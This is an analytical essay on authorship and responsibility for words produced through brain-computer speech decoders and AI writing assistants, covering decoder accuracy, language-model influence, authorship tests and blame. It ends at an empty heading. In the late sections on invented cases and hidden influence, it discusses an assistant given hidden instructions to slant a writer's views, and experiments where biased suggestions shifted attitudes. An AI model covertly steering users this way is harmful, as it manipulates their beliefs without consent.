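Language models also influence corrections, because a model proposes replacement words that fit the rest of the sentence. If Martin selected "missed" to change it to "mixed", the suggestions might be "forgot" and "skipped", which are closer in meaning to the error than to the word he wanted. He could settle for one of them, much as writers in the autocomplete studies kept suggestions that seemed good enough. An on-screen keyboard lets Harrell enter a word that no model has proposed. When he used it, 76% of the sentences were fully correct after editing, compared with 65% when he used the other editing tools.

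### The sentences he lets stand

In tests where Harrell copied sentences from a screen, the newer decoder got up to 99.2% of the words right. Accuracy was above 99% at about 31 words per minute when he tried to speak aloud, and 96.5% at about 50 words per minute when he mouthed the words silently. He normally mouths them because it tires him less and he can correct the errors.

Decoding was less accurate in daily use. Of the 183,060 sentences he produced at home, he rated 53.3% as correct straight away, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. The remaining 7.7% were incorrect. These are percentages of sentences, so they are not directly comparable with the percentage of correct words in the copying tests. But if 96.5% of words were right and errors fell at random, about 70% of ten-word sentences would contain no mistakes.

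Several things could explain the gap between 70% and 53%. The daily figure covers 19 months, including the period before the researchers fixed a major calibration bug and installed the newer decoder. Harrell also often runs several sentences together, and a longer utterance leaves more room for error. Fatigue and topic affected accuracy too. Card and colleagues acknowledge that decoding was not consistently as accurate in free conversation as in the tests. Nobody can independently check Harrell's ratings, though he estimates that he presses the wrong button for less than 1% of sentences.

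He therefore left at least one error in about a third of his sentences, or some 62,000. He calls a sentence mostly correct if at least two thirds of its words are right. One such sentence was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", and a stranger could not tell which of its words were wrong.

In the supplement to the paper, Harrell says he now checks every sentence with a single mistake to see whether he can correct it, because the researchers told him how important this was. He skips sentences that the decoder got so wrong that they are, in his words, "completely hot garbage". When he opens the correction screen, he thinks he gets the sentence completely right 30% to 40% of the time. Three or four times a week he turns the rating feature off, either because his chair is too far from the eye tracker or because he needs to talk quickly in an emergency.

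Another reason to leave errors alone, according to Peracha and colleagues, is that a mostly correct sentence is often enough in conversation, whereas a written report may need to be exact. They also point out that other people can see from his rating how accurate the sentence is. A visitor who sees him select "mostly correct" knows not to hold him to every word. If he pastes the same sentence into an email, the reader will probably not see the rating.

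An error left in place may also affect later sentences, because the language model now uses recently decoded sentences as context. This context usually helps it choose sensible words, but if "missed" stays on the screen, the model may be more likely to decode Martin's next sentence as being about a missed dose. Very short replies, including many refusals such as "no" or "not yet", are also difficult. Harrell says the decoder works much better on sentences of more than three words, which give it more context.

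### Releasing and retracting a sentence

After rating a sentence, Harrell can play it in his synthetic voice or send it to his computer as text. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues discuss this as a "first-read" approach, in which the user sees a draft before deciding whether to release it. It gives him strong executory control over the voice and his messages. He has less control over what people in the room read, because the monitor shows his words as the system decodes them and keeps recent sentences on screen to help visitors follow the conversation.

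A device that turns brain activity directly into a voice gives the user no draft to check. A veto signal could let the user cut the voice off, but some of the damaging words may already have been spoken. Sankaran and colleagues note that the user may then have to say more to correct the error. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues doubt that a veto counts as guidance control, since it stops a sentence without improving it.

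Martin's further sentence has to go through the same decoder. If he tries to say "I said mixed, not missed", he depends on the distinction the decoder got wrong. He would do better to spell the word or say that the nurse combined two medicines. The manager can help by asking what he meant and giving him time to answer. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues recommend such checking, but warn listeners not to keep doubting a statement the user has repeatedly confirmed.

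### Privacy, filters and the weight of the language model

Harrell's menu includes a privacy mode in which the system saves no data. The published accuracy figures therefore leave out anything he said in that mode, which may include some of his most personal conversations. The mode keeps what he says from the researchers, but not from people who can see the screen or hear the voice.

The menu also has a filter that censors adult language. With the filter on, the output can differ from what Harrell tried to say even if the decoder makes no mistake. If he turns it on because his daughter has a friend over, he has chosen the omission himself. If a hospital turned on such a filter without telling Martin, his complaint might sound milder than he intended, and the manager might underestimate how upset he was.

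Sankaran and colleagues also suggest letting users adjust how much weight the language model has in the decoder's scoring rule. Martin could lower that weight before discussing the operation, though the decoder would probably make more errors elsewhere. Lowering it would not necessarily give him more control. Sankaran and colleagues argue that, as long as decoding from the brain remains imperfect, a language model usually brings the output closer to what the user meant.

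### Choosing a reply that a machine has written

That argument applies to a model that works like autocorrect, choosing among sentences that fit the user's attempt to speak. Sankaran and colleagues distinguish this from autocomplete, in which the model predicts what comes next. A drafted reply goes further than autocomplete because the model can write the whole answer before the user has attempted a word.

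Brad Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, uses a Neuralink brain implant to control a computer cursor. In 2025 he described using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to suggest replies during conversations. When a friend wanted a gift idea for someone who loved horses, one of Grok's suggestions was a bouquet of carrots, and Smith chose it. The implant company Synchron had announced a similar feature in 2024, which used OpenAI's models to offer replies that a user could select.

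Smith had full executory control over the carrot joke because he could have ignored it, but his guidance control was much weaker. Choosing one of four drafts conveys at most two bits of information (log₂ 4 = 2), however long the drafts are. His choice showed which reply he preferred, but the model supplied everything that distinguishes the joke from other possible jokes. In the reverse case, a leaked thought, the user supplies the words but does not decide to say them.

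Designers can give users more say over the drafts. *Why So Serious?* (2024) tested four interfaces for making humorous comments with people who use communication aids. One offered complete suggestions to accept or reject. Another let users steer the suggestions with keywords, a third let them pick the part of the conversation to respond to, and a fourth let them choose keywords and develop them through associations. Each added step gives the model more information about what the user wants to say, but it also takes time, and a joke may not work if it comes late. The five participants were willing to give up some agency for speed when timing was critical. Because the study had so few participants and covered only humour, it is weak evidence of what users would prefer when making complaints or medical decisions.

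Users may also want drafts that sound like them. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues describe interviews in which potential users of brain-computer interfaces wanted a personalised language model to express their personality, especially with people close to them. Some worried that it might "reveal too much". If a model were trained on Martin's old messages, its drafts might reproduce his jokes convincingly, but they could also include something he had told only his wife. The old messages would not contain his opinion of last night's nurse, so he would still have to supply that himself.

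### When an exact reply comes too late

Suppose Martin had Harrell's system and it decoded his complaint about the nurse correctly. He would need about eight seconds to say it. Finalising a sentence of that length takes a little over a second, and selecting "Done", a rating and the play button takes between half a second and a second each. The manager would therefore hear the complaint after ten to twelve seconds. If Martin had to correct a word, the wait could easily grow to half a minute or more.

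The manager can wait that long, but a group of friends may have changed the subject by then. Before Harrell had the decoder, he depended on an assistant who painstakingly interpreted "a tiny percentage" of what he wanted to express, and keeping up with a conversation was "out of the question". Now, he writes, "I am part of the conversation." He can help his daughter with a problem at school and join in family games, so for him less assistance would not mean more self-expression.

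One of the three improvements he most wants is real-time decoding straight into a voice. This would give him more control over timing by letting him interrupt, hesitate and answer at once. But he would no longer have a draft to read before pressing play.

Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest letting users switch between settings, with quick speech for everyday talk and slower, more controlled speech for something like consent to a medical procedure. Sankaran and colleagues also want users to be able to trade speed for accuracy when the stakes are high, as in legal testimony. But users may not know in advance which setting a conversation will need. A nurse who has been chatting with Martin about the weekend may ask whether he took his evening dose while his device is still set for quick speech.

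## How to test whose words they are

If Martin's device garbles a remark about the weekend, somebody can ask him to say it again. A refusal of surgery, a will or an accusation against a nurse needs more care, because other people will act on it in ways they may be unable to undo. Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues (2022), in *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities*, point out that in Canada only the patient can consent to an assisted death or to donating a kidney while alive. A doctor who relied on decoded consent would commit a crime if the law did not accept it as valid. The law often excuses a reasonable mistake about consent, but usually only if the doctor took reasonable steps to check. Nobody has settled what those steps would be for speech decoded from the brain.

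Disbelieving decoded speech can also harm the person who relies on it. Chandler and colleagues cite a survey in which 45% of 40 adults who used communication aids said they had experienced crime or abuse, most often by professional staff such as personal assistants, teachers and medical personnel. If a nurse neglects Martin, he cannot report it to a manager who dismisses whatever the device prints.

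### What courts and doctors accept

The law allows many means of communication. In England and Wales, section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires that, to make a decision, people be able to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate their decision by talking, signing "or any other means". The Canada Evidence Act lets a court hear a witness with a physical disability "by any means that enables the evidence to be intelligible". But intelligibility is a weak safeguard when a decoder uses a language model, because the model makes wrong sentences as intelligible as right ones.

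Courts have little experience even with simpler devices. In *Byndom v. State*, a 2001 Arkansas case that Chandler and colleagues describe, a woman with cerebral palsy and intellectual disabilities accused a man of sexual assault. She used a Dynavox, a touchscreen computer that speaks typed words and stored phrases. A rehabilitation worker had asked her yes/no questions to find out which statements to store for the trial. The trial court excluded the stored statements as hearsay but allowed her yes/no answers, and the jury convicted the man. The appeal court upheld the conviction, holding that using the device was not hearsay when the user was present and could answer directly with the words and phrases she wanted.

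A court could also treat decoded text as the output of a machine. US courts have held that an automatically generated map marker and laboratory readings are not hearsay, because no person asserted them. Ivan Ramirez, a law student, argues in JURIST's *Brain Decoders Create a New Federal Evidence Problem* (2026) that text decoded from a defendant's brain could avoid the hearsay rules for the same reason, although jurors would take it as the defendant's own words. He proposes that courts require independent corroboration before prosecutors use such text to incriminate anyone. Martin's situation is different because he chooses to speak, but corroboration would help his manager too. The medicine chart may show whether the nurse missed a dose or mixed one, which would test the accusation but not whether Martin made it.

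For courts in England and Wales, The Advocate's Gateway's *Using Communication Aids in the Justice System* (2025) advises lawyers to check before the hearing that a device contains the vocabulary the witness will need, make sure the court can see its screen, allow extra time and avoid leading questions. In one of its examples, a defendant who could not speak in court typed his answers, which appeared on the court's screen letter by letter while an intermediary read them out without intonation. The guidance covers devices operated by hand, switch or eye gaze, but not brain signals or word prediction. A court watching Martin's screen would see his words appear but not how much of them the language model had supplied.

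Doctors may need more from a patient than reliable yes/no answers. The neurologist James Bernat, whom Chandler and colleagues cite, considers them inadequate for a decision such as ending life support, which calls for detailed and repeated discussion. In *Neuronal Testimonial*, Haushalter (2018) studied the use of brain-computer interfaces to question conscious patients diagnosed as vegetative. She thought US courts were unlikely to accept their answers as testimony, but saw a better chance of using them in healthcare decisions.

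### The lesson of facilitated communication

Facilitated communication, an older technique, shows what can happen when people judge authorship by impression. In Australia in the 1970s and 1980s, Rosemary Crossley began supporting the hands or arms of teenagers with cerebral palsy so that they could point to letters or pictures. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, a sympathetic account, explains that the original aim was to withdraw the support as the person's skill grew. The method spread to people with autism and intellectual disabilities, many of whom appeared to have language skills that nobody had suspected.

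People acted on the typed messages. According to *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, a court allowed a girl with cerebral palsy to leave her institution after she asked to through a facilitator. In the United States, several people typed allegations of sexual abuse, and investigators had to establish whether these came from the disabled person or the facilitator.

Giving the user and the facilitator different information can show whose words are being typed. Douglas Wheeler and colleagues did this in 1993 with 12 people at an autism centre in New York State, chosen as its most competent users of facilitated communication, and nine of their facilitators. The researchers showed each user pictures of familiar objects and asked for their names. Sometimes the facilitator could not see the picture, and sometimes the user typed without physical help. In other trials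 the user and facilitator each saw a picture hidden from the other, and the two pictures were either the same or different. SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts* includes the published summary.

When the pictures differed, the only correct names typed were those of the pictures the facilitators had seen. If a user saw a cup and the facilitator saw a hat, the answer might be "hat" but never "cup". *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the method, reports that judges found no clearly correct answer to the user's picture in 180 trials. The facilitators believed in the method and had expected the study to support it. Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the facilitators were determining the answers without knowing it.

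A study by Eberlin and others in the same year tested 21 people with autism before and after 20 hours of training. When the facilitators could not see or hear the questions, none of the 21 showed unexpected literacy. Some facilitators had reported new abilities during the training, so their impressions could not replace a blinded test. In 2014 the systematic review *Facilitated communication and authorship* found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". A later review by Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, found nothing to change that conclusion.

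The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), which represents speech-language pathologists, took a firmer stance against facilitated communication in 2018. ASHA's *Facilitated Communication* calls the method "a discredited technique that should not be used" and says that nobody should treat messages produced with it as the disabled person's own. ASHA's reasons include false allegations of abuse and the loss of time that users could spend getting effective help. The position does not apply to people who type independently.

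The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) opposed this statement and a companion one on the rapid prompting method, in which the helper usually holds a letter board instead of the user's hand. ASAN objected that ASHA had not worked closely with non-speaking people, had relied on anecdotes and a lack of research, and might take language away from people with no comparable alternative. The charge of relying on anecdotes does not fit the statement on facilitated communication, because that method had failed controlled tests for decades. The charge is stronger against the companion statement, because researchers had barely tested rapid prompting. ASAN also asked professionals to assess each person individually, which is reasonable and can include a blinded test.

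Researchers still disagree about the letter-board methods. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that a new review found 5,856 studies mentioning them, none of which met its standard for testing authorship. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal objects that the review excluded eye-tracking and analyses of movement and style, and advocates argue that blinded tests make people anxious and more likely to fail. Anxiety could explain wrong or missing answers, but it cannot easily explain why the correct answers in 1993 matched the facilitator's picture.

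### How a decoder differs from a facilitator

Like a facilitator, Martin's decoder combines his input with a prediction of what he will say. Chandler and colleagues worry that predictive software could make the result "closer to facilitated communication", since an observer cannot follow how brain signals become words. In both cases, a person's confidence doesn't show whose words they are. Martin's wife may sincerely believe that the device expresses him perfectly, just as the facilitators believed that their help expressed the people they assisted.

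But engineers can measure a decoder's influence far more easily than a facilitator's. They train it on sentences whose wording they know and can test it on other known sentences. Harrell's decoder was highly accurate in copying tests, and facilitated communication has no comparable result. Engineers can also rerun a recording without the language model, whereas nobody could separate the facilitator's expectations from the movement of a hand. And a facilitator could see and hear the room, while a simple language model has only the general patterns of its training text. That difference shrinks if the model uses the recent conversation as context or drafts replies to questions picked up by a microphone.

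Martin can also read the output and reject it, if he has a way to. Finkelstein notes in *Breaking the Silence with Direct-Speech Brain Computer Interfaces* that someone with no other means of communication may be unable to tell anyone that the decoder was wrong.

### Testing decoded speech

In the simplest test, Martin copies sentences. A tester draws them at random from a list that the developers have not used for training and shows them only to Martin. He tries to say each one, and someone else compares the output with the list. The list should contain as many refusals as acceptances, because a decoder biased towards "I do want the surgery" would score well on a list of mostly acceptances. The list also needs to be long. If Martin copied 50 refusals and the decoder reversed none, the true rate of reversals could still be nearly 6% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/50)).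 To bring that limit down to 1%, he would have to copy about 300 refusals with no reversals.

Copying shows whether the system can get Martin's words onto the screen that day. It cannot show that he means them, or that the decoder works as well when he talks freely about the night nurse. Freudenburg and colleagues summarise an argument by Stephen Rainey that experienced users learn to work around a device's limits, so what they mean can drift from the literal meaning of their words. If the decoder often fails on "surgery", he may have got used to saying "procedure", and a new doctor might not know which procedure he means.

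To check that information comes from Martin, a tester can show him a picture that his wife, the operator and the software cannot see, and ask him to name it. If the tester picks at random from 20 pictures each time, a system that ignored Martin would have at most a one in 20 chance of being right, whatever its language model predicted, and at most a one in 8,000 chance of being right three times in a row. If the model uses recent conversation as context, the tester can recreate the different-picture trial by showing Martin a cup while the text on screen is about hats.

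Private memories are harder to use because whoever scores the answer has to know the right one, and a model trained on Martin's old messages might already have the name of his first dog. Passing the test shows that the system can convey new information from him, but it does not show that every later sentence is his or that he understands the operation. If he fails, the decoder may lack the word he needs.

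To check a decision, the doctor can ask the question again in reverse. If Martin answers yes to "Do you want the surgery?", he should answer no to "Do you want to refuse the surgery?" Two yeses suggest that the decoder is biased towards "yes", that he misheard or that he is agreeing with whatever people ask. One consistent pair is weak evidence, because a device that produced yes and no at random with equal probability would give consistent answers to half of all pairs. Five pairs all pointing to the same decision would occur by chance about once in 500 times (2 × (1/4)⁵). The doctor should spread the questions out among others, since many reversed questions in a row are tiring and confusing. Reversed questions don't help if a language model has the question and drafts the answer, because the model can easily give consistent answers without Martin.

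Confirming a sentence through a second channel avoids some of these problems. Chandler and colleagues suggest a separate brain signal with which the user approves or rejects each decoded sentence. An eye movement or a letter board would be even more independent, provided nobody guides the user's choice. If the decoder reversed a refusal 2% of the time and the eye signal failed 5% of the time, independently, both would fail together once in 1,000 times. But exhaustion or pressure from a relative could affect both at once. It is also better for Martin to state his decision from scratch than to approve a sentence on the screen, because people often approve wording that overstates their view.

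The second channel may disappear as ALS progresses. Poppe and Elger (2023), who study end-of-life decisions made through brain-computer interfaces, point out that people who expect to lose all movement can train an interface while they can still answer with their eyes, so that others can compare the two sets of answers. They suggest that doctors might accept less certain communication from someone repeating a long-held wish. They also want robust, replicable evidence, because allegations of research misconduct have damaged trust in earlier reports of communication with paralysed ALS patients.

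Even perfect decoding would not show whether a person has the capacity to decide. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* warns that it can be especially hard to check whether a person with severe communication problems has understood the risks and benefits. The surgeon could ask Martin to explain in his own words, without using drafted replies, what will happen if he refuses.

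### Weakening the language model or scrambling the signal

In the remaining test, engineers rerun the decoder on a saved recording, first with less weight on the language model and then with the brain signal replaced by noise or by a recording of another sentence. If the decoder still produces the same sentence after the brain signal is replaced, that sentence did not depend on what Martin was trying to say.

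This check has exposed serious problems in systems that read brain activity through the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG). *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) trained and tested models on real EEG and on random input, and got similar scores. In many tests, the software was given the correct previous word before each prediction, which at least tripled the scores. Without that help, the models often began with "He was..." whatever the person had been reading. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) treats the finding as a sign that many decoded words came mainly from the language model. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) repeats the original team's advice to test every such system against noise, without supplying correct words, and to report the size and certainty of any advantage.

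Brain activity can still matter when a decoder uses a strong language model. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes a decoder that used brain scans to reconstruct the meaning of stories. When its developers replaced the scores based on brain activity with random ones, its performance fell to chance. The phoneme error rates given earlier are evidence that the brain signal matters for the implants too.

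Testing a decoder with noise instead of brain data works only if the noise contains no clues to the answer. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) found that a system choosing among known sentences ranked the correct one first 66.3% of the time when it received only noise, because the length of each recording revealed the answer. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) therefore adds a control that matches real brain data with the wrong words. In its experiments, the best weight for the language model fell as the decoder combined more observations, then levelled off. If implants behave the same way, Martin could repeat an important sentence several times so that the decoder could rely less on the language model.

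Unlike the other tests, this one can be applied to a sentence somebody has already acted on. If "missed" becomes "mixed" after a small reduction in the weight given to the model, the manager has good reason to doubt the complaint as printed. But if the brain signal fits both words equally well, the engineers can show only that the model chose the word, and they would still have to ask Martin which one he meant.

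### What a writing log can establish

Nora could point to a log of her writing session. A full log contains every key press and deletion, every suggestion with the time it appeared, and what the writer did with it. Hers would show that she typed "because" and stopped, that the line about pollution and shoppers then appeared, and that she pressed Tab without changing it. That is strong evidence of where the wording came from but weaker evidence about her thoughts, since she might have been about to type the same thing. A log of hand-typed text also doesn't prove that the writer composed it, because she could have copied a chatbot's answer from her phone.

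The share of words in such a log that the writer accepted doesn't show who supplied the ideas. Nora accepted 11 of the 20 words in her comment, or 55%. Those 11 words contain both reasons for closing the centre, while the nine she wrote herself contain the whole proposal to close it. If she had read the suggestion and typed "we'd have less smog and busier shops" herself, the accepted share would be zero, although the reasons would still have come from the assistant. If she had been looking for a way to mention asthma and had accepted a sentence that did so, the share would be high, although the idea was hers. The share also doesn't measure how suggestions influence people who accept none.

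It is more informative to list the claims in the finished comment and check whether each appeared first in Nora's typing or in a suggestion. The proposal appeared first in her typing, and the point about shoppers in the suggestion. But this shows only the order in which the claims reached the screen. The point about pollution also appeared first in the suggestion, though she had been thinking about her daughter's asthma. A note of her reasons, written before she switched the assistant on, would be better evidence than the log or her memory a week later.

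The log threatens the writer's privacy because it keeps what the writer decided not to say. If Nora typed a sentence about her daughter's illness and deleted it, her readers would never see it, but anyone with the log could. Recordings from Martin's implant raise the same problem, and they are more intimate. Chandler and colleagues cite an Ohio case in which prosecutors charged a man with arson after police obtained the data from his pacemaker. They warn that people who depend on a device may face scrutiny that others don't.

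Nora could keep the log on her own computer and release only the part about the shops. A sceptical reader would then have to trust that she had not altered it or left out something that mattered.

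## Who is responsible for the claim

A writing log or brain recording can help show where words came from, but it cannot settle who is responsible for them. If Martin's complaint turns out to be wrong, the nurse may want an apology, but it is not obvious that Martin owes one. Nora may have to defend a sentence she did not compose.

### Producing a sentence and owning what it says

Maslen and Rainey distinguish responsibility for producing a sentence from ownership of its content. Responsibility for producing it depends roughly on how much control the user had and what he could foresee. A user without full control can still be responsible for the result if he knew that the tool sometimes goes wrong and used it anyway.

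Ownership matters more for speech than for movement. Someone steering a brain-controlled wheelchair across a room has a clear goal and will seldom care which way the chair goes round the table. Speakers often start with only what Maslen and Rainey call "hazy intentions". When they do, they have no finished sentence in mind to compare with the output, so ownership cannot simply mean that the output matches what they intended to say.

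Maslen and Rainey consider a sentence the user's own if she would endorse it after thinking critically about it, knowing that the device had influenced it. She could endorse it because it fits the values, desires and beliefs she has held over time or, if it does not fit them, for other reasons she could give. They deliberately set a low standard, so a predicted stock phrase can meet it even if she gave it no thought.

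The bar may be too low for suggestions that match the writer's views. Nora supports the closure, so almost any argument for it fits her outlook, including arguments she could not defend. She also cannot easily reflect neutrally once she has read the suggested sentence. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user of a speech device who thinks, "now I think of it, I actually do stand by it!" The user sincerely endorses the sentence, but the device helped cause that endorsement.

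Maslen and Rainey use this distinction to divide the blame. Suppose Martin's device voices a passing thought that the nurse is an idiot. If he knew this sometimes happened, the nurse can blame him for leaving the device running, but should not take the insult as his considered opinion. This seems right, although foreseeing an error cannot be enough for blame. If it were, Martin would be to blame for every mistake his decoder makes simply because he talks, since every user knows that decoders make mistakes. Blame is fair only if he had a reasonable alternative, such as reading a draft before making a serious accusation.

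Ownership in this sense also differs from feeling in control. Some people feel estranged from an action they performed through a brain-controlled device, even when the device did what they intended. The legal scholar Nita Farahany has argued that praise or blame is misplaced when people do not identify with an action as their own. Maslen and Rainey reply that the missing feeling is a reason to investigate what the person controlled and knew, but does not by itself remove responsibility.

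### How much control responsibility needs

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential account of the control that responsibility requires. Suppose a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls. Unknown to her, the instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go left. She could not have gone left, but she turned right for her own reasons, so on their account she is responsible for the turn.

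She has what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. Her action comes from a "mechanism", a process such as deliberation or habit, that is her own and moderately responsive to reasons. The process is moderately responsive if it lets her recognise which reasons are stronger, in a pattern that makes sense, and act on at least some of them. She makes it her own by coming to see herself as the source of its results and as a fair target for reactions such as gratitude and resentment. They do not think responsibility also requires regulative control, the power to bring about a different outcome.

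In the design of speech devices, guidance control means having a say in the content and wording of a sentence. Martin has little of this control when he picks a drafted reply from a list. He can still have guidance control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense if he picks the reply for his own reasons and would have picked another had he seen a good reason to.

Rainey (2022), in *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*, adapts their account to speech neuroprostheses. He imagines a user sitting through a long conference talk. She thinks "when will this end?" to herself, whether deliberately or not, and the device says it aloud. Nothing has malfunctioned, and her brain activity caused the words, yet it seems unfair to hold her responsible for the interruption.

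Rainey concludes that users need regulative control over a device's speech as well as the ability to cause it. They must be able to disown a sentence, confirm it or correct how other people take it. Even a perfectly decoded "when will this end?" might express hunger or eagerness to ask a question, but listeners will probably hear rudeness. Rainey suggests a "first listen", the spoken counterpart of reading a draft.

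This seems too strong as a condition for responsibility. If Martin tries to insult the nurse and an accurate device with no cancel button says exactly what he intended, he is as responsible as someone who shouted it. But Rainey also writes that the more uncertain it is how a sentence came about, the more room there should be to revise the account of it. This makes his argument more convincing as a rule for listeners, who should give the user a chance to disown a doubtful sentence before they hold him to it. A user could abuse that chance by blaming the decoder for an insult he regrets, though engineers could sometimes expose this by rerunning the saved recording.

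Fischer and Ravizza's original account already explains what went wrong with "missed". Martin had guidance control over making a complaint, because he decided to complain for his own reasons. But the device printed "missed" even though he had a reason to say "mixed", so the choice of that word did not respond to his reasons, and he lacked guidance control over it.

### Choosing words to suit the machine

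Experienced users may choose words because the device handles them well. In *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* (Rainey, 2023), a user whose device produces unpleasant "s" sounds wants to praise a "seriously strong espresso" but settles for "What a powerful little coffee". Another finds that imagining the nonsense phrase "lettuce no watch youth ink" makes the device say "let us know what you think" more clearly. A user might also accept predictions in someone else's dialect because overriding the language model is tiring.

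In each case, the reason for the message differs from the reason for the particular words. Rainey argues that users own such sentences less fully than ordinary speech, and that synthetic speech should be seen as a new communicative practice modelled on talking. Rainey probably overstates the difference. People speaking a foreign language also avoid words they cannot pronounce, and we still consider the message theirs.

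His argument does give listeners a reason not to read too much into phrasing. If Martin calls the nurse "bad" because his decoder cannot produce "inattentive", the manager should not infer contempt. Rainey recommends extra charity when interpreting people who speak through these devices. Listeners should apply that charity more to tone and word choice than to the basic message, or it becomes an excuse for ignoring what the person said.

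### Why people should still be held to their words

Speakers already answer for words they adopt from speechwriters, slogans and friends, and it would be strange if nobody answered for the same words because a language model proposed them. If saying "the software wrote it" were enough to avoid responsibility, people could publish anything an assistant suggested and nobody would have to defend it. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues note that a device may reduce a user's responsibility even though nobody can sensibly blame the device. Someone harmed by a false statement still needs a person or company who can correct it.

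It is also unfair to disabled speakers to doubt their authorship too readily. Ordinary talk is full of borrowed phrases, slips and half-formed thoughts, and listeners do not ask people to prove that they chose each word. If they demanded such proof only from Martin, he would face a test that nobody else does. Excusing him from everything he says would also disadvantage him, because people who never hold him to his words have less reason to act on them.

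Maslen and Rainey consider the objection that they set the bar too high, and agree that critics should not exaggerate the problem. They answer that device speech differs from ordinary speech because an algorithm contributes to it and because hearing the device speak may change what the user thinks he meant. But Nora's comment has both features, since an algorithm supplied her reasons and reading them changed her view. If these features justify asking who authored Martin's claim, they equally justify asking who authored Nora's.

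A fair rule therefore applies to every speaker and depends on the likely source of error and the stakes. A hotel clerk on a bad phone line reads the dates back to every caller. A surgeon who asks every patient to confirm a decision in their own words does not single Martin out, even if his answer takes longer. Maslen and Rainey likewise separate the standard for calling a sentence the user's own from the standard for how sure others should be before they act on it. The second standard can be higher for important decisions.

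### Five cases

Causal source, ownership and accountability can be tested on five invented cases:

- Nora types "Councillor Hale opposes the plan because", accepts the suggestion "he owns shares in the city's car parks" and posts the sentence. Hale owns no such shares.
- An assistant with hidden instructions to favour the closure keeps raising the benefits for shops. Nora notices nothing, writes about them in her own words and comes to believe in them.
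- Martin is using a device that turns brain activity directly into a voice. He tries to say "mixed", and it says "missed" before he can stop it.
- Martin's text decoder prints "The night nurse was rude again" when he tried to say "rough". He notices, decides that it is close enough and plays it aloud.
- The manager asks about the nights. From four drafted replies, Martin picks "The ward is understaffed, and I often wait an hour for help." He does wait that long, but he knows nothing about staffing.

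| Case | Causal source | Ownership | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| False suggestion about Hale | The model supplied the accusation, and Nora published it | Possibly hers, if she would endorse it on reflection | Nora must correct it, and the company must deal with it at least once it knows |
| Unnoticed influence | The suggestions supplied the topic, and Nora the wording | Hers if she still endorses the view after learning of the slant | Nora must defend or withdraw the claim, and whoever set the slant answers for it |
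| Error spoken at once | The decoder chose the wrong word | Not Martin's | Martin can clarify what he meant, and the provider answers for the fault |
| Near miss left standing | The decoder chose the word, and Martin let it through | Partly his, as a rough version of his complaint | Martin should correct it if the difference matters, and the manager should ask |
| Drafted reply | The model wrote it, and Martin selected it | His as to the waiting, doubtful as to staffing | Martin answers for choosing it, and the developer for a draft that added a fact |

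Nora may own the claim about Hale even though it is false. Maslen and Rainey ask whether she would endorse the sentence if she knew that software had shaped it, and she could know that without knowing that the sentence is false. If she already distrusts Hale, she may well endorse it. Whether or not she would, Hale can demand a correction, because Nora published a factual accusation that she could have checked. Rainey cites the philosopher Walter Glannon's point that acting in ignorance can itself contribute to a harm. Nora did not know that the claim was false, but she also had no grounds for it.

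When the loudspeaker plays "missed", the manager should ask Martin what he meant, because only he knows. Asking does not imply that he is to blame. As in Alston's account of assertion, he becomes liable if he leaves the error uncorrected, but only if he had a practical way to correct it.

"Rude" is harder to judge. Martin saw the word and released it, so he can hardly complain if the manager gives the nurse a talk about manners. But correcting it may take him most of a minute and a lot of effort, and letting a word through because he is tired is weaker than endorsing it. Since rough handling could injure him, a manager who knows how the device works has good reason to ask what the nurse did.

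The drafted reply shows why a whole sentence can be the wrong unit for assigning responsibility. Martin could describe his waits in detail if the manager asked, but he could not defend the statement about staffing. He chose the reply because its second half was true. The developer could have avoided the problem by limiting the draft to what Martin had told the system, or by letting him delete half a sentence.

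### Whether hidden influence excuses the writer

Nora has a better excuse for the view about shops than for the accusation against Hale, because she did not know that anyone had instructed the assistant to take a side. In Glannon's summary of Fischer and Ravizza, guidance control requires that we "acquire our reasons autonomously", and a hidden slant seems to interfere with that.

A critic could reply that this would excuse almost everyone. Advertisements, newspapers and friends shape people's opinions, often without their noticing or remembering, but people still have to defend what they say. For Nora's excuse to work, something must distinguish the assistant from ordinary persuasion. Three possible differences are her awareness of the influence, her ability to resist it and the designer's intention.

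Someone who reads an election leaflet can see which party printed it and allow for that. Most people in the 2023 co-writing experiment could not do this because they did not recognise the assistant's slant. This supports the excuse, but awareness cannot be the whole difference between the two cases. Warnings about the bias did not reliably protect people in the later experiment, so Nora's view might have shifted just as far if she had known.

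That result suggests that writers find it hard to resist a change of attitude even when they have been told to expect it. But the average changes were small, and participants could delete sentences. Nora could have looked up what happened to shops in other cities. If strong evidence that those shops lost trade would have stopped her from posting, her decision was still responsive to reasons in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. Her excuse would be much stronger if the assistant had also hidden contrary evidence when she looked for it, or posted text without her approval.

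The designer's intention makes little direct difference to Nora, because a slant that the model acquired by accident would affect her in the same way and be just as hard to notice or resist. Intention matters mainly to how much blame the designer deserves. It matters to Nora indirectly if it leads the designer to target the moments when writers are least likely to resist, for example by having the model suggest a topic just as they run out of ideas.

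Hidden influence therefore reduces Nora's blame for coming to believe that the shops will benefit, but she still has a duty to answer the shopkeeper because she chose to make the claim in public. Once she learns of the slant, she should reconsider her reasons, and if she repeats the claim, she can no longer say she did not know. The excuse is weakest when she could have resisted the influence simply by looking for evidence, as with the accusation about Hale.

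### How people assign blame and credit

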